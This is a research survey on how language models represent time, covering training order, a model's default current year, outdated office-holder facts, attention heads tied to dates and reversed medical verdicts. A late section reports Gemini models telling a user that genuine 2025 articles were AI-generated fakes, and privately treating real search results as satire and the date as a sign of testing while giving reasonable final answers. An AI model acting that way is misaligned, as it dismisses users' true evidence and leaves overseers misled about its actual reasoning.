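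The order in which a model learns from texts can differ from the order in which they were written. A developer could train a model on this year's news first and on newspapers from 1950 last, and the 1950 newspapers would then be the most recent thing it had learned. In ordinary training the texts come in random order, so their position is unrelated to when people wrote them. Knowing when a text was written helps a model predict it, whereas knowing when the model last saw similar text helps only if texts on the same subject tend to appear close together in training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider this explanation less plausible for models trained in random order.

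Training order and the dates of texts do coincide when training is chronological, as in the experiment by Fabre and colleagues, or when a developer updates a finished model with the latest news. A probe fitted to articles' years in such a model might detect training order and still predict the years very well. Traces of training order aren't limited to invented names, either. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes a test that can detect whether one model derives from another, even after further training. It checks whether the probabilities the second model gives to the first model's training texts correlate with the order of those texts in training.

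Training on text in random order may not remove the problem completely. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, training three times as long on one set also moved that set towards the recent end. The web has more text about recent people and events than about most older ones, so a direction that reflects the amount of training might correlate with dates in any model, including Llama-2.

One could distinguish time of writing from order of training by training two copies of the same model on the same news articles, one from oldest to newest and the other from newest to oldest. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the directions for training order were nearly parallel in models they had trained separately from the same starting point, so a probe fitted on the first copy should also work on the second. There, it would put the articles in chronological order if it had found the time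 of writing, or in reverse if it had found the order of training.

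## What year a model takes the present to be

Unless the prompt gives the present date, a model has to rely on a default year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, by van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford, measures that default in two ways. The two results nearly agree in a finished model, but most attempts to change one barely change the other.

### The year in the grammar and the year in the answer

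An English speaker in 2026 will probably continue "In 1960 there" with "was" and "In 2040 there" with "will". Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models the prompt "In [year] there" for a range of years and compared the total probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". A model's tense-based year, which the paper calls the associative current year, is the first year for which the past forms are less probable. They counted present and future forms together because the present tense can also describe future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

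A model's stated year is the one it gives when asked. The researchers averaged the answers to ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" Base models have learned to predict text but have not been further trained to answer questions, so the researchers gave them openings to complete, such as "Today, the year is".

Across 13 base models, the tense-based year differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. It matched the cutoff year in four models, was one year off in seven, and was two years off in two. All but one of the misses were too early. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years. Over half of the remaining error came from OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The monthly version gave January 2029 for that model, five years too late.

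Counting how often each year appears with each tense would give much the same result. If a collection of text ends in December 2023, every sentence about 2023 was written that year or earlier, so many are in the present or future tense. Sentences about 2015 include eight more years of writing in retrospect, so more of them are in the past tense. Van Adrichem and colleagues made these counts in samples of OLMo2's training text, which came in two stages. Counts of the exact phrase switched tense at 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. Between the stages, the year at which the small OLMo2 model switched tense moved from 2021 to 2023, and the larger model's moved from 2022 to 2024.

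The switch also seems to depend on seeing a year written as a number. When the researchers named an event instead, as in "During the Paris climate talks, there", the OLMo2 models preferred the past tense for every event, even the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. Sentences that begin this way are usually about the past, so the phrasing alone may explain the result.

### Why a model's knowledge seems to end early

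An older method of estimating the cutoff, from *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), gave dates that were too early for all of the same 13 models, by an average of 2.71 years. *Dated Data* took about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. It ran a model on the first 512 tokens of each version, averaged the perplexity for each month, and took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. If a page named one mayor until 2019 and another afterwards, a model trained mostly on the older version would assign the newer name a lower probability, which would raise its perplexity on the later versions.

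Models trained on the Pile, an open collection of text, best predicted Wikipedia pages as they stood in March 2020, the month the Pile's makers copied Wikipedia. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model best predicted the pages as they stood in mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in its training data came from versions older than 2023.

Cheng and colleagues found two reasons for this. First, developers get most of their text from Common Crawl, a series of sweeps of the web, and a sweep from 2023 still contains many Wikipedia pages as they were in 2016. Even RefinedWeb, a collection that excluded Wikipedia's own site, included Wikipedia articles that other sites had copied. Second, the programs developers use to remove duplicates miss copies that differ only in spacing or footnote numbers. A model may therefore see many old versions of a page and the newest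 version only once. The Pile avoided the problem because its makers deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times. A model trained on a version of the Pile without those repeats had an earlier effective cutoff.

The perplexity method's average error of 2.71 years comes almost entirely from newer models. The method was off by six months on each of the five Pile models, about the same as the tense test. On the other eight, it was off by about four years on average, compared with about one for the tense test. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Cheng and colleagues wanted to date the Wikipedia text a model predicts best, not the last text it received. Old copies probably affect the tense test less because a page from 2019 contains little about 2022. Ten extra copies of that page make a model better at predicting it but hardly change which verb the model predicts after "In 2022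 there".

A model's own account of its cutoff is less reliable than either method. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked many models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which the answers suddenly got worse. xAI's Grok-4 did well on events up to late 2024, which fits xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024. But when asked, Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before the date after which its answers got worse.

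The quality of some models' answers dropped twice. Claude Sonnet 4's answers got somewhat worse in February 2023 and collapsed in December 2024, and Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such drops may correspond to separate phases of training. But five models from four developers had their first drop within about a week of each other in February 2023. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in the web text that all the developers use, seems at least as likely an explanation.

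### Where the stated year comes from

Before fine-tuning, OLMo2 does not consistently give the same year as the present. The 1-billion-weight base model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts, and it assigned the year it gave a probability of only about 6%. A base model's training text provides little basis for a consistent answer because it was written in many different years. "Today, the year is" could come from a page written in 1998 or one written in 2022.

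Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of requests and good responses. After this step, every prompt produced 2023, with an average probability of 60%. That was both the cutoff year and the most common year in the examples.

Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on altered data to separate the effect of learning to answer questions from the effect of the years in the examples. In one version they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The resulting model gave 2021 on every prompt that produced a year, with a probability of 19%. In eight other versions they shifted every number between 1000 and 9999 by a constant, and the stated year moved by the same amount, to within a year. The model trained on examples set 200 years in the future gave 2223. Learning to answer questions was enough to make the model give one consistent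 year, but the numbers in the examples largely determined which year.

A default learned in this way is out of date for most of the time the model is in use. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, had a declared cutoff of January 2025 and was released that May. During its first year of use, the current date was on average about ten months past the cutoff. Without a date in the prompt, the best guess would be later than nearly all of the training text, but examples full of the cutoff year teach the model to give that year instead.

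### A direction that sets the tense

Van Adrichem and colleagues also searched OLMo2-7B's activations for what determines the tense. They used distributed alignment search, which Fadnavis and colleagues had applied to date arithmetic. The model processes two prompts, say "In 1650, there" and "In 3050, there", and the researchers copy the value along one direction from the second run into the first. The swap succeeds if the predicted next word changes from "was" to "will". Training adjusts the direction to make as many swaps as possible succeed.

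Copying the value along a single direction was enough to change the tense, at the last token of the year and in layers 4 to 22. A random direction gave the right tense for 14% of pairs, the share in which both prompts call for the same tense. The search found no direction that worked in a network with random weights. Copying values from prompts without a year, such as "In Amsterdam, there", usually failed to change the tense.

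Values copied from four-digit numbers that were not years, in sums such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is", did change it. At least 97% of the swaps succeeded between layers 1 and 6, but the rate fell to 62% at layer 18 and 15% at layer 24. The early layers seem to represent only what sort of number it is, while later layers seem to also reflect whether it is a year. The published sums use no number above 2001, so it is unclear whether 2500 in a sum would produce "will" as reliably.

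The swap is stronger evidence than a probe because it is a causal intervention. But it counts as a success whenever the model produces the right tense, so the direction may encode only whether a number falls before or after about 2023.

The researchers found no comparable direction or location for the stated year. They switched off parts of the network, five layers at a time, while the model answered differently worded questions about the date. Different parts mattered for "What is the current year?" than for "Current year:". The most influential token was often the first one in the prompt, even when it was unrelated to time.

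### Attempts to move the year

If one internal date controlled both measures, changing it should change both. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on the 1-billion-weight OLMo2. They first put "The current year is" and a year in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question, for each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A version they had fine-tuned with a dated system prompt gave the year in the prompt in 94.6% of cases, but its tense-based year matched in 1.7%, or six of the 351. Without that fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

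They also tested the models fine-tuned on shifted years and two weight-editing methods, which change selected weights so that certain prompts produce a new answer. They aimed one edit at the stated year and the other at the tense. The table gives the stated year followed by the tense-based year for seven of the eight targets.

| Target | Year in the prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit for the stated year | Edit for the tense |
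|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
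| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

The 1.7% average includes many years that no user would claim as the present, such as 1903 and 2240. For 2029, the only target in the table a few years after the cutoff, the prompt moved both measures to exactly the right year. Neither the average nor this one success shows how reliably prompts work for realistic dates.

Fine-tuning moved the tense-based year forward by up to about thirty years but hardly moved it back. The original training text contains many past-tense sentences about 2005 and almost none about 2035, so a few past-tense examples about 2035 may have been enough to move the year forward. Shifting the years in the examples by 200 probably failed because nearly all of them then fell after 2100. The model still learned almost nothing about the tense for 2024, and the tense-based year is the first year for which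 the model does not prefer the past tense.

A single switching year also hides any later returns to the past tense. Van Adrichem and colleagues scored each model's tenses across all 351 years by cross-entropy, the average surprisal of the correct tense (here with natural logarithms). The model fine-tuned towards 2223 scored 0.31. If it had preferred the present or future for all 201 years from 2022 to 2222, each year would have added at least ln 2, or 0.69, to the total, and the average could not have been below 0.40, so it must have gone back to the past tense for some of those years.

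The tense edit brought the tense-based year within six years of every target. The researchers did this by supplying the correct tense for 80% of the years between the old present and the new one, which is more like correcting individual years than changing a single setting for the present. The stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

Larger models gave mixed results in the prompting test, the only test the researchers ran on them. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 always gave the requested year with both 9 billion and 27 billion weights, but its tense matched in only 1.1% of cases at the smaller size and 53.3% at the larger. Google's Gemma 3 did worse on both measures with 27 billion weights than with 12 billion. All these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may behave differently.

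### The most recent Olympics

A third way to find out what year a model takes the present to be is to ask it for the latest instance of something that recurs. A model that names PyeongChang as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics is answering as if the date were between 2018 and 2022. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose 18 such facts, including Nobel prizes, heads of government and the Chinese zodiac, and worded each in three ways.

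The two OLMo2 base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff in 4% of cases, a real but older answer in 81%, and an invented one in 15%. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer in 54% of cases and gave the current answer in 25%. When they did answer, the years their answers implied were closer to the cutoff but still varied from fact to fact.

We would expect a model trained on many old copies of text to give old answers. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports that models often encode the newer answer too but give the older one. The 81% may also partly reflect a weakness of small models, since *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that larger Qwen models' answers matched up-to-date answers more often.

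In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) had already found this lag in Llama 2. They had GPT-4 generate questions from Wikipedia tables and kept 20,148 whose answers had changed at least four times since 2000. The model's cutoff was September 2022, but its answers fitted 2019 best. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version on 5,000 questions with the answers for 2022, without mentioning any date. On questions from different Wikipedia pages, its F1 score against the 2022 answers rose from 17.2 to 27.9. Putting the year and a few examples in the prompt instead worked almost as well (27.4).

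The improvement was no larger for questions that resembled the training questions, so the model had probably not just memorized answers. Fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years had no such effect. Fine-tuning on an older set of ordinary questions moved the answers towards 2017, perhaps because the set dates from around then. Developers may therefore change a model's default year without intending to.

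### A deployed model that rejected the date

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 just before its release. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes him as saying that the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025". When he showed it articles and images from that year, it replied that they were AI-generated fakes and pointed out details that supposedly gave them away. Karpathy then noticed that the search tool was off and turned it on, and the model looked up the date and accepted it. He suspected that he had an early version with an out-of-date system prompt, so this one conversation doesn't show how the released model behaved.

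Users reported milder forms of the problem in released models. Earlier in 2025, a contributor to Google's developer forum wrote that Gemini 2.5 had attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty system clock (*Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, 2025). When the user pointed out the mistake, the model apologized and then described April 2025 as about a year away.

*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (February 2026), a user's report, is closer to the laboratory result because the prompt contained the correct date. When asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini 3 correctly named Pete Hegseth. But in its displayed reasoning, it had treated the search results as satire or an alternate reality, and in another conversation it took the 2026 date as a sign that it was being tested. The final answers were nearly always reasonable, so a user who read only those would have thought the model had accepted the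 date.

Training a model to predict text may encourage this response, because dates after the cutoff appear in its training data almost only in fiction, forecasts and mistakes. GPT-3.5 had also tended to reject newspaper articles with future dates as inauthentic. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns more generally that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts what it has learned. The reports don't show how often any of this happens, and Google may have introduced the behaviour through later training.

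### Whether there is one internal calendar

Gurnee and Tegmark's timeline is evidence that models represent dates in order. The experiments on the present suggest that small models, at least, have no single representation of the current date. In one OLMo2 model, verb tense and the year the model states both point to about 2023, but its answers about recent events point to various earlier years. The tense and stated year could agree without a common source, because the training text and the fine-tuning examples both happened to end around 2023.

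Zhao and colleagues' result is the best evidence for some connection. If each fact had its own default, training on 5,000 answers from 2022 would not have updated the answers to unrelated questions. Many facts must share something in the model, though it could be a general preference for newer answers rather than a date. Neither team tested the other's measure, so we don't know whether Llama 2's tense or stated year changed along with its answers. Another useful test would be to change the value along OLMo2's tense direction and see whether the model names a different president.

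Models also appear to contain information about which of their facts are out of date. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to six models to predict whether a fact, such as who coaches a team, had changed since the model's training cutoff. Given one fact that had changed and one that hadn't, the probes scored the changed fact as more likely to have changed 80% to 93% of the time. The weights can't contain news from after the cutoff, so the probes presumably detect how likely a fact was to change soon. The probes' directions were almost perpendicular to those for whether an answer was correct and how uncertain the model was. The paper does not compare them with a direction for the current year, or claim that the models use this information when answering.

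The failure to change tense and stated year together is also relevant to the test in which a researcher changes a date and checks whether connected things change with it. A time-indexed world model or a dated-belief model would pass if it had a single setting for the present. With that setting at 1988, it would give the year as 1988 and also write "In 2005 there will be". The small OLMo2 model gave the year as 1988 but didn't use the future tense for 2005. This counts against a single setting for the present in either kind of model, but doesn't favour one kind over the other.

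## Models that know the new office-holder but name the old one

A language model that names a former president when asked for the current one may never have learned the new president's name. It may also have learned both names but still assign the older one a higher probability, because years of training text mention it. A better-worded question may be enough to fix the second problem, but the first requires supplying the name through a search tool or more training. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, by Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), tries to separate the two cases and measure how common the second is.

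### Telling a disfavoured name from a missing one

Hossain and colleagues took 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. In one, the French presidency passed from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande in May 2012. They included a change only if the outgoing person had held the post for at least 180 days, long enough for text about them to accumulate.

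The researchers tested four base models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They did not let the models write freely, but compared the probabilities of the two names. For a name a with n tokens after a question x, the score is

s(a, x) = (1/n) Σ ln P(aᵢ | x, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁).

Averaging over tokens stops long names from scoring low merely because they are long. Let q be the undated question ("Who is the head of state of France?") and q′ a version with a date from the successor's term ("As of 2013, who was the head of state of France?"). A record is a conflict if

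s(old, q) > s(new, q) and s(new, q′) > s(old, q′).

In other words, the model prefers Sarkozy when the question has no date and Hollande when it has one.

A model that knows neither name in this role could meet both conditions by chance. Hossain and colleagues therefore kept a record for a given model only if s(new, q′) was at least −3, or a typical probability of about 5% per token. They call such facts recoverable.

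This filter is looser than it sounds, because the later tokens of a name are easy to predict from the first. Suppose the model gives the first token of a four-token name a probability of 1 in 100,000 and each of the others 90%. The average log-probability is −2.96, so the name passes. The filter partly measures whether a model can finish a name, which a model can do without connecting the person to the post.

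### How many conflicts there were

| | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Mistral (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records with a recoverable newer name | 28.2% | 39.8% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Conflicts among these | 4.1% | 7.1% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Newer name preferred after: | | | | |
| – putting a date before the question | 61.4% | 78.2% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| – asking for the most up-to-date fact | 41.6% | 27.8% | 15.4% | 19.3% |
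| – patching one layer | 72.3% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 81.6% |
| – an edit along one direction | 51.5% | 61.7% | 29.3% | 38.2% |
| – an edit along a random direction | 25.7% | 17.7% | 24.1% | 31.2% |

The last five rows are percentages of the conflicts. The researchers selected only cases where a dated question beginning "As of" produced the newer name. With a second wording, which puts "In 2013:" in front of the undated question, the models gave the newer name in only 61% to 81% of the conflicts.

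Asking for the most up-to-date fact worked much less well, and it should not have worked at all in records where both names are outdated. For example, neither Sarkozy nor Hollande is the current president of France, since Hollande left office in 2017. The 8,746 changes concern only about 5,450 countries, clubs and companies, so many of the successors had themselves been replaced by the time the models were trained. When a model prefers the older name in these records, it is not choosing an outdated answer over the current one.

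Many conflicts may also be near-ties, where any rewording could change which name the model prefers. Across all the records, the models preferred the older name 53% to 54% of the time when the question had no date. With a date from the successor's term, they still preferred it about half the time. The published rates imply that adding the date switched 7.3% of Llama's preferences from the older name to the newer and 2.8% the other way. For the smallest model, the two figures are nearly equal, at 2.4% and 1.9%.

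Chance can't explain all of the conflicts, though. Mistral and Llama shared 193 of them, and chance alone would produce fewer than 40. Conflicts were most frequent for heads of state and, in the three larger models, for changes made in 2020 and 2021, when there was less time for articles about the successor to accumulate in the training text. This fits the idea that models give the older name because it appeared more often, but Hossain and colleagues did not count the names in any training data.

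### Copying and shifting the activations

To find out where in the model the date takes effect, Hossain and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a model on the dated question and recorded the last token's activations at one layer. They then ran it on the undated question, replacing the activations at the same place with the recorded ones. At the most effective layer, this switched the model's preference to the newer name in 72% to 85% of conflicts. In roughly the first 60% of the layers, it had almost no effect.

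Patching so late in the network gives little evidence about where a model stores the preference. In Llama, the most effective layer to patch was the last one. Activations copied there determine the prediction for the first token of the name, so the patch is nearly the same as copying the answer. The result does show that the date has affected the activations at the last token by that point.

The second intervention is more informative because it carries no particular answer with it. The researchers subtracted the activations for each undated question from those for its dated version and averaged the differences over many conflicts. The result is a direction d, roughly what adding a date does to the activations. They then added it to the activations h of an undated question:

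h′ = h + αd,

where α sets the strength. This switched 29% to 62% of conflicts to the newer name. A random direction of the same length switched 18% to 31%, so a good many conflicts give way to almost any disturbance. The larger Qwen model shows a gap of 44 percentage points between the two, while in Mistral it is only 5.

These figures come from conflicts that were also used to help define the direction. On countries, clubs and companies that were not used to define it, the edit switched 32% to 54% of the answers. It also changed 15% to 21% of the answers on comparison records that had no conflict. The edit worked even at early layers where patching had no effect. The researchers therefore claim that the direction matters, but not that the preference sits at one layer.

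Adding a direction can change a model's answer even if the model does not normally depend on that direction. In Llama-2, Elbadry and colleagues found that adding a direction computed from outdated and correct answers lowered the score of the outdated name, but removing the same direction changed none of the model's answers to 300 questions.

A practical system would have to recognize conflicts from the undated question alone. Hossain and colleagues trained a probe to do this, but they report that it did not work. Given one conflict and one ordinary record, it ranked them correctly 47% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All the success rates in the table therefore apply only when the conflicts have already been identified.

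The results also don't carry over to ordinary writing. When the models' answers were unrestricted, they were often definitions, such as that the head of state of Sri Lanka is the President. With a date in front of the question, the models wrote the newer name in only 1% to 15% of conflicts. In the larger Qwen model, the date raised the share of answers with the *older* name from 10% to 26%. The authors attribute the poor answers to the use of base models, which have not been trained to answer questions. They add that their rates do not estimate how often users meet such conflicts, and that a manual check of a sample of the records is unfinished.

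### Attention heads that carry the date

If a date in the question changes the answer, some part of the network must connect the date to the answer. Attention heads move information from one token to another, and a model of this size has hundreds of them. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that matter only for facts that change.

They took questions such as who was president of South Korea in 1999, 2004 or 2009, and estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the answer. A connection e counts as important if

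ln P(answer | with e) − ln P(answer | without e)

exceeds a threshold. They did the same for facts that do not change, such as the number of sides of a triangle. In Llama-2 7B, two heads appeared in almost all the networks of important connections for dated facts and in none of those for unchanging ones. Park and colleagues call them temporal heads, and found one each in Qwen 1.5 and Phi-3-mini. They then disabled these heads.

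| | Llama-2 7B | Qwen 1.5 7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated facts (probability of right answer) | 29.7% → 25.6% | 22.4% → 19.8% | 35.4% → 26.0% |
| Unchanging facts (probability of right answer) | 61.8% → 61.7% | 62.7% → 62.6% | 59.8% → 60.6% |
| General questions (F1) | 55.4 → 54.9 | 49.7 → 49.5 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

With the heads turned off, the models gave more probability to people who had held the post in other years. The damage was selective, but Llama-2 kept most of its performance on dated facts, so other parts of the network must also carry information about the date. Park and colleagues found several other heads that mattered for some dated facts but not for others.

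The two heads in Llama-2 also mattered, though less, when the question identified the year as the one when Athens hosted the Summer Olympics, so they probably don't respond only to four-digit numbers. In another test, the researchers took one head's output from questions the model had answered correctly about a year, and added it to a question where the model had confused the same year. The model's answer for the Russian president changed from Vladimir Putin to the correct answer, Dmitry Medvedev. This worked more often with the temporal head than with any other head they tried.

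Elbadry and colleagues traced information about the year through six models by patching activations between pairs of questions that differed only in the year. In the first half of the network, replacing the year token's activations was enough to restore the other year's answer. This no longer worked in later layers because the information had moved to the name of the country or club in Llama-2 and Mistral, and to the last token of the prompt in the other four models.

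### Five kinds of answer, and which ones a probe can detect

A wrong name can be out of date in more than one way. Elbadry and colleagues sorted six chat models' answers to 3,511 questions, each about a particular year. They compared each answer with the full list of people or companies that had held the position, and noted whether the holder had changed since the model's training cutoff. The examples come from Llama-2, for which they used a cutoff of September 2022.

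| Category | Changed since cutoff? | The model names | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Chair of the Bank of England in 2014: Carney |
| Anachronism | No | A former holder | Owner of Dynabook in 2020: Toshiba (correct: Sharp) |
| Stale-recall | Yes | Someone who left before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026: Tuchel (correct: Luis Enrique) |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024: Wolf (correct: Shapiro) |
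| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on the list | Coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026: Bilić (correct: Jelavić) |

The six models gave 396 obsolete-current answers and 454 stale-recall answers. Only the obsolete-current answers are the best a model could do without news from after its cutoff. The stale-recall names, more than half of these outdated answers, were already out of date at the cutoff, and the models had either missed the later name or given it too little weight. Another 2,139 answers were confabulations, though gaps in Wikidata's lists may account for some of them.

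The probes for changed facts described in the previous section did far better than the probe for conflicts, picking out the changed fact in 80% to 93% of pairs. On the same task, methods based on a model's confidence or consistency averaged 49% to 56%, because models often give an outdated name with full confidence.

Some of this success comes from knowing which posts change hands often. As a comparison, Elbadry and colleagues built a score that ignores the model altogether:

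1 − exp(−ρ × years since the cutoff),

where ρ is how many times a year the holder changed before the cutoff. A club that replaced its coach five times in ten years has ρ = 0.5, so after two years the score is 63%. This ranked 71% of pairs correctly, against 91% for the probes on the same questions. For positions that had never changed hands before the cutoff, the score is useless, but the probes still managed 78%.

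In another test, the researchers asked two models with different cutoffs the same questions about positions that had changed hands between those cutoffs. The probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score at least 97% of the time. But the researchers had trained each probe on labels based on its own model's cutoff, so part of the difference may come from the labels rather than from what the models represent.

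The difference between this success and the failure to detect conflicts is not very surprising, because the question is more informative for the first task. It is clear from the question that it is about a football coach, who will probably have left within three years. Which of two known names the model ranks higher may depend on small differences in probability that can't be inferred from the question.

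Earlier work had found evidence that models encode changeable facts differently from unchanging ones. *MULAN* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 kinds of fact that change, such as a player's team, with 22 kinds that do not. Linear probes told the two apart with 74% to 89% accuracy on kinds of fact they had not seen, while a classifier that used only the words of the questions reached 60% to 64%. Llama-2 gave the first token of its answer an average probability of 28% for changeable facts and 55% for unchanging facts with a single answer. Most of the models also accepted a made-up correction more readily when the fact was changeable. These results may only mean that models have learned which kinds of sentence have several common endings, although changeable facts also differed from unchanging facts with many correct answers, such as a country's neighbours.

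### One name tested against many dates

These results could suggest that models store a fairly orderly record of who held which post when. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, tested this more strictly with TimeStress, a set of 521,000 statements about 2,003 well-known facts. Each statement combines a date, a question and an answer, such as "In 2011, who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama". A model wins a comparison if it assigns the answer a higher probability after a correct date, such as 2011, than after an incorrect one, such as 1998.

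The five most robust of the 18 models won 72% to 83% of their comparisons on average. A stricter measure counts only the facts for which a model won every comparison. The best model on that measure, Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights, scored only 6%, and most of the others scored 2% or less.

Perfection is hard to achieve because each fact involves hundreds of comparisons. A model with a 99% chance of getting each of 300 independent comparisons right would be perfect on only about 5% of facts. The kind of mistake matters more than the 6%. Among facts on which a model got at least 95% of comparisons right, 9% of the incorrect dates that beat a correct one were at least three times the length of the fact's validity away from its midpoint. For Obama's presidency, that means dates before 1989 or after 2036, which somebody who knows when he was president would not choose over a correct date.

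Models that were right about a year were also not reliably right about its months and days. When a model was perfect on a fact with one kind of date, such as whole years, it was not perfect with another kind, such as exact days, in 38% of cases. A model that represented Obama's term as an interval would infer that he was president on 15 March 2011 from the fact that he was president throughout 2011.

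The probabilities were also highest for dates within the correct period and fell gradually outside it, whereas a record of terms in office would change abruptly at the start and end dates. Years in which a fact began or ended scored well above incorrect years, even though the fact held for only part of them. Ammar Khodja and colleagues suggest that writers mention those years together with the fact more often, because elections and resignations make news. If so, the probabilities would reflect what people wrote about together, which is closer to B(t, p) than to I(t, p).

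In the office-holder experiment, Hossain and colleagues fixed the date and compared two names, and the models chose the right name about half the time. In TimeStress, Ammar Khodja and colleagues fixed the name and compared two dates, so a general preference for a famous name cancels out. Reversing the query helped TLM-1 with the presidents for the same reason. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because TimeStress has more famous facts, larger models and many incorrect dates that are easy to reject. But the results suggest that asking for a name can hide part of what a model has learned about dates.

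### When medical opinion changes

Some claims become outdated because the world changed, as when France got a new president in 2012. When doctors stop recommending a treatment, its effect on patients has usually stayed the same, and only the evidence or their reading of it has changed. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested models on such medical cases in *Facts Fade Fast*, using reviews by Cochrane, an organization that collects the trials on a medical question and updates its conclusions as new trials appear.

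The researchers found 512 questions on which Cochrane had changed its verdict. Eight models had to classify the evidence as supporting a claim, refuting it or insufficient, without seeing the reviews. They gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. Random guessing would give it 33% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the models favour outdated verdicts. Six of the eight matched the outdated verdicts better than the new ones, by up to 4.8 points of F1, while Llama 3.3 70B matched the new ones better by 7.4 points.

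Older research seems to influence models more than recent research does. Averaged over several models, scores on the full set of 16,501 questions were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before. The titles of older reviews also appeared more often in OLMo 2's training text than those of recent ones, much as old copies of Wikipedia pages outnumber new ones.

Most of the changed verdicts moved to or from "not enough evidence", rather than replacing a mistaken belief like the 48 chromosomes. In 2011, for example, a Cochrane review found too little good evidence on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 there was enough to say that they may help a little. "There is not enough evidence" was therefore an outdated claim, true in 2011 but not later, like a claim about who is president. The published totals imply that 237 of the 512 changes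 started from insufficient evidence and 160 ended there, which leaves 115 in which reviewers went directly from supporting a claim to refuting it or the reverse. Vladika and colleagues do not report results for these 115 separately.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected clearer reversals, 87 of them medical. One concerns the routine use of beta-blockers after a heart attack in patients whose hearts still pump normally. Twelve models answered almost perfectly on reversals settled years before their training. Accuracy on recent reversals fell to 61% for a small Qwen model and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. The recent questions may also be inherently harder, because the two groups cover different topics.

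They also tested whether giving a date makes a model treat old advice as outdated. For 50 reversals in their full collection, which also covers law, software and company policies, they showed the model a document with the earlier recommendation and varied only the date of the question. The date alone made little difference to whether the model followed the document. When the prompt also stated when the recommendation had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases.

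A model that had learned when opinion changed should not have needed that help. But a document in the prompt strongly influences a model's answers, so this is a hard test of what the model itself has learned. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, changed 74 of 83 correct medical answers when given a single outdated document.

In the two largest models, Ahmed and colleagues swapped the activations for the question's date between a prompt in which the advice still applied and one in which it no longer did. In Llama 3.1 70B, this multiplied the odds between the two answers by about 2,500. Swapping the activations for the document's date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect. Some of the attention heads responsible also contributed when the model compared ordinary numbers with a threshold. This suggests the model was checking whether one date comes after another, which requires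 no knowledge of medical history.

### What this adds to the four tests

These experiments come closest to a test that changes the date inside a model and checks whether connected facts change together. Adding dates to the question, patching and disabling heads all changed the answers, so the models do use dates. Hossain and colleagues also found that a single direction averaged over all five kinds of post worked about as well as a separate one for each, which suggests that adding a date affects many facts in a similar way. But all these studies scored one fact at a time. The office-holder records include both presidents and prime ministers, so a researcher could check whether France moves from Sarkozy and François Fillon to Hollande and Jean-Marc Ayrault together, or whether the model gives a mixed pair.

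For events after the cutoff, Elbadry and colleagues' probes do not favour either kind of model, because both kinds could learn from past articles that clubs often replace their coaches. The probes do not predict who the successor will be.

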